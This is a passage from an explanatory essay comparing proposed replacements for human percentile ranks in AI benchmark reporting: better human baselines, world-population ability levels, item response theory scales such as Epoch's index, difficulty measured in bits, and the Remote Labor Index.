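Elsewhere in the same system card, OpenAI uses a better name, "win rate", for a similar measure. Biology experts compared o1's answers to questions about biological risks with human experts' answers, and preferred o1's for accuracy 75% of the time.

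## Measures proposed in place of human percentiles

Replacements for the percentile rank can differ in whether they remove the need for a norm group and whether they provide equal units. Researchers have proposed collecting better data on people, placing models on a statistical scale of ability, deriving difficulty from the questions themselves, and comparing a model's work directly with a professional's. Each of these is harder to understand than "better than 90% of test-takers", although that phrase can mislead.

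### Better human baselines

A human baseline is the result people get on the test a model takes. Many tests don't have one. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers that compared models with people and 305 that did not. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 papers that introduced tests made up of questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit.

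Whether a model beats people can depend on such details. Kang and colleagues tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks, and varied how long people saw the image and whether they read the question first. Every question in the main experiment had two options, so guessing would score 50%.

| Time with the image | Question appears | Accuracy of online participants |
|---|---|---|
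| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before and after | 81.0% |

Thirteen of 20 models outscored people in the first condition, but only six did in the last. Few benchmark builders would show an image for only 80 milliseconds, so this contrast exaggerates the usual problem. But even with unlimited time, showing the question first raised accuracy by five percentage points.

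On the V* benchmark, the published human score is 98.95%, while participants in the easiest condition got 60.6%. The two scores come from different sets of questions and answer formats. V* also tests small details in large images, and the participants couldn't zoom in.

Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring. They want researchers to report the viewing time, question order, image size and resolution, viewing distance, response format, number of participants per question, and how far participants agreed. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a similar checklist for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. If a developer uses a human baseline, its report should answer three questions:

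- Who were the people, and how did the developer recruit them?
- How did they score, and how did their test differ from the model's?
- How did the developer get them to perform at their best?

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible, and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the full checklist. All three reports included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

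Another 2025 review, by Wei and colleagues, focused on human baselines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the problems it found: small or convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues cite the same review when discussing claims that a model is "above human average" made without defining how expert the humans were.

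A better baseline shows who is in the norm group, but it still needs such a group and doesn't make percentile points equal. The model's score can still be reported as a percentile, as in the protocol that Burnell and colleagues proposed for measuring progress toward AGI. In practice, though, most baselines are a single average. If people averaged 81% and a model got 85%, a reader can't tell from those figures whether the model beat 55% of them or 95%.

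Romero and colleagues would replace the percentile with a level based on everyone in the world. If p is the share of the world's people who would answer a question correctly, the question's level is

L = −log(p) / log(B)

If B is 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and one in a thousand can answer a level 3 question. Romero and colleagues use data to estimate a separate B for each kind of ability.

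The world's population is the broadest possible norm group, but nobody has tested it. Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how the whole world would do, based on results from school tests such as PISA and other cognitive tests. They checked the method by predicting the results of full samples from those of subgroups, and the best versions had low errors. They could not check the estimates for the whole world this way because there are no real results to compare them with.

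They describe the levels as a ratio scale in Stevens's sense, but equal steps on the scale are equal ratios of headcounts. A drop from 50% to 40% in the share of people who can answer a question is a tenth of a level, while a drop from 11% to 1% is slightly more than a whole level. Like the normal curve equivalent, this is a rule for stretching percentiles, and neither the logarithm nor the normal curve is a discovery about ability. The levels are still easy for a lay reader to interpret, since anyone who knows B can turn a level back into "one person in a thousand".

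### A scale of ability without people

Item response theory, which relates an examinee's chance of success to the gap between ability and difficulty, can put models on a scale without any human results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI keeps up to date. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question and predict the share a model gets right:

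score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. A computer program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit 1,324 published scores. Because different benchmarks have tested some of the same models, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

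The table below uses capabilities that Ho and colleagues published in late 2025. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The harder benchmark is invented, with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the harder benchmark | e^capability |
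|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% | 4.95 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 16% | 8.08 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 2.65 | 93% | 65% | 14.15 |

For GPT-5 on the harder benchmark, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−4 × 0.15)), or 65%. The capability gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to a difference of 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and 62 on the harder benchmark, so raw scores are a poor measure of how far apart the models are in capability. On a given benchmark, however, equal gaps in capability multiply the odds of success by the same factor, as with an Elo-type rating.

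This is why people often treat such scales as interval scales. Ho and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiplying them all by a constant and adjusting the slopes, leaves the predictions unchanged. Stevens allowed these same changes for an interval scale. Epoch's public index uses two fixed points, as Celsius does. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), these are Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

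But adding and multiplying are the only harmless changes to the ability scale solely because Ho and colleagues chose this formula. Any change that keeps the order gives an equally valid model if the formula changes to match. Frederic Lord, who wrote the story about the football numbers, raised this objection in 1975, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) repeats it.

The last column of the table shows such a change, with K = e^C. The predicted score on WinoGrande is then K / (1 + K), a similar formula works for every other benchmark, and all the predictions stay the same. In the original units, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (0.49) is almost as big as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (0.56). In the new units the steps are 3.1 and 6.1, so the second is nearly twice the first. No benchmark score could show which version is right. The usual units are convenient, and equal steps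 in them are equal changes in the logarithm of the odds, but they are equal amounts of ability only if one decides to define ability that way.

The index depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data, even though it has no human norm group. Romero and colleagues call a population of models a "very volatile" reference point because AI is changing so fast. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models had yet done well on them. They also assume that a single number captures a model's ability, but the medical exam results gave reason to doubt this. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several did worse than predicted on one that involves images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

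A capability score gives a lay reader almost none of what made a percentile meaningful. Ho and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what a capability of 2.6 means. They suggest using the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit, which helps only people who have used both. They also fit a formula that converts capability into a time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Like a percentile, a time horizon depends on which people are used for comparison. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie its index to anything outside them, but that this makes the result harder to interpret.

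### Difficulty in bits

Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty only from examinees' answers. If every current model fails a question, the estimate shows only that the difficulty is high. Hernández-Orallo proposes a test, C-test ONE, that calculates difficulty from the question itself. Examinees see the start of a sequence and must give the next five terms. A question's difficulty is the amount of help that a small language model, called the reference machine, needs to continue the sequence correctly.

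The help is a hint in words. An unexpected hint carries more information, so it costs more. If the reference machine has read the start of the sequence and gives the hint a probability P, then

difficulty = −log₂(P) + log₂(number of tokens the machine writes)

for the hint that makes this total smallest. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and the unit is the bit. A hint with a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10 bits.

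One sequence cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week: 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday, and so on. Examinees see 13 terms, including only four tastes. The main reference machine, Qwen3-14B, went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste, both without a hint and with the hint "basic tastes". With "5 basic tastes", it gave the fifth, umami. That hint contributes 31.6 bits to the difficulty and the 1,184 tokens the machine wrote contribute 10.2, for a total of 41.8 bits. The twelve models that took the test got this question right in 14 of 36 attempts.

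One proposed measure defines a model's ability as the difficulty, in bits, at which it has a 50% chance of success, estimated from a curve fitted to its results on 51 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is about 160 bits, Gemini 3.8 Flash's is 143 and Claude Haiku 4.5's is about 87. Calculating these scores doesn't require a norm group of people or other models.

However, they need a reference machine, and changing it changes the numbers. With a weaker machine, Qwen3-8B, the sequence of tastes needed a longer hint, and its difficulty came out at 74.9 bits. Models' abilities are about 1.46 times as high under Qwen3-8B as under Qwen3-14B. Hernández-Orallo argues that this is only a change of unit, like the change between two temperature scales that both start at absolute zero. The published results are mostly consistent with this. GPT-5.6 Sol has about 1.8 times the ability of Claude Haiku 4.5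 under Qwen3-14B, 2.0 times under Qwen3-8B and 1.9 times under a third machine, Phi-4-reasoning. The Qwen3-8B ratio is the least reliable, because it uses an ability of about 240 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, when the hardest question on that scale has a difficulty of 190 bits. Still, a score in bits is incomplete without the name of the reference machine, just as a percentile is incomplete without the name of the comparison group.

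The argument that bits are equal units comes from the theory of search. A general method for solving such problems tries possible rules, starting with those that need the fewest bits, and each extra bit doubles the time the search may take. Equal steps in bits therefore multiply search time by equal factors. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 73 bits over Claude Haiku 4.5 corresponds to a factor of about 10²². Neither model searches this way, so it remains an open question whether equal steps in bits are also equal steps in ability.

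Difficulty measured in bits predicts which questions models fail, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success. But counting the characters in the original description of each sequence gave −0.68, so much of the ordering can be predicted without any theory. Non-answers also count as failures. Claude Sonnet 5 gave no answer in 56 of 213 attempts, mostly because it reached its length limit. Doubling the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens didn't reduce the share of replies cut off, so Hernández-Orallo thinks a longer limit is unlikely to change the model's results.

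A reference machine can't fairly take its own test, because a question is included only if the machine has already continued it correctly, with or without a hint. Hernández-Orallo calls this contamination by construction. To look for further bias, Hernández-Orallo gave Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning the 28 questions that both had been able to continue. Qwen3-14B solved 21 and Phi-4-reasoning solved 15. Each machine's own difficulties predicted its successes better than the other machine's did, by 0.18 in correlation for Qwen3-14B and 0.07 for Phi-4-reasoning. For the twelve other models, it made almost no difference which machine's difficulties were used (0.02). Excluding the machines from the ranking was clearly right, but the size of the bias is uncertain because there are only two machines and the 28 questions are among the easiest in the test.

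Ten of the twelve models also have a score on Epoch's index. The correlation between the two measures is 0.87, and the rank correlation is 0.76. This agreement is encouraging because the two scales use different data and different definitions of difficulty. With only ten models, however, the 95% interval for the 0.87 correlation runs from 0.53 to 0.97, which is too wide to show whether equal steps on one scale match equal steps on the other.

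The test leaves plenty of room for higher scores. Its hardest question is rated at 380 bits, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 27% of its attempts at the ten questions rated above 190 bits. A lay reader loses even more than with Epoch's index, because no people took the test and nobody knows how many would have thought of umami.

### Forty-one percent of projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with people on paid work instead of exam questions. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any files needed, and the work a professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

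An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three evaluators compare the two pieces of work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on six projects, a rate of 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its announcement of the model.

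The automation rate counts projects, each done by a different professional, so a rate of 41% doesn't put Claude Fable 5.2 at the 41st percentile of freelancers. Suppose 41 of 100 projects are audio editing and 59 are animation. A model that edits audio better than every professional but can't animate would have a rate of 41%, though it would be above the 99th percentile of audio editors and below the 1st percentile of animators.

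A 50% pass rate also isn't the point at which AI matches people. If a second, equally skilled professional did every project, their work would be better than the original as often as it was worse. Ties count as passes, so the second professional's pass rate could be anywhere from 50%, with no ties, to 100%, with all ties. Mazeika and colleagues didn't measure this rate, so there is no human figure to compare with the 41.3%.

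The index still has a norm group of sorts, with one person per project. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, so the index compares AI with experienced professionals. Comparing AI with newer freelancers would probably raise the rate.

Like percentile points, percentage points of the automation rate are equal only as counts. Some projects took professionals more than 100 hours, but each adds only as much to the rate as a short one. In 2025, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had a rate of 2.1%, but the projects Grok 4 completed were worth $858 and Claude's were worth $1,280. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% therefore doesn't show how many times more capable AI became. To detect progress on projects that agents still fail, Mazeika and colleagues also calculate an Elo-type rating from comparisons between agents, with the human standard fixed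 at 1,000.

This is the easiest of the four proposals for a lay reader to understand. "Its work was at least as good as the professional's on 41% of projects" describes work that people pay for. The index leaves out jobs that involve teamwork or talking to the client. It also doesn't show how the model ranks among professionals. Finding that rank would require many freelancers to do the same projects, and each additional freelancer per project would add more than 6,000 hours of work and over $140,000 in cost across the whole set.
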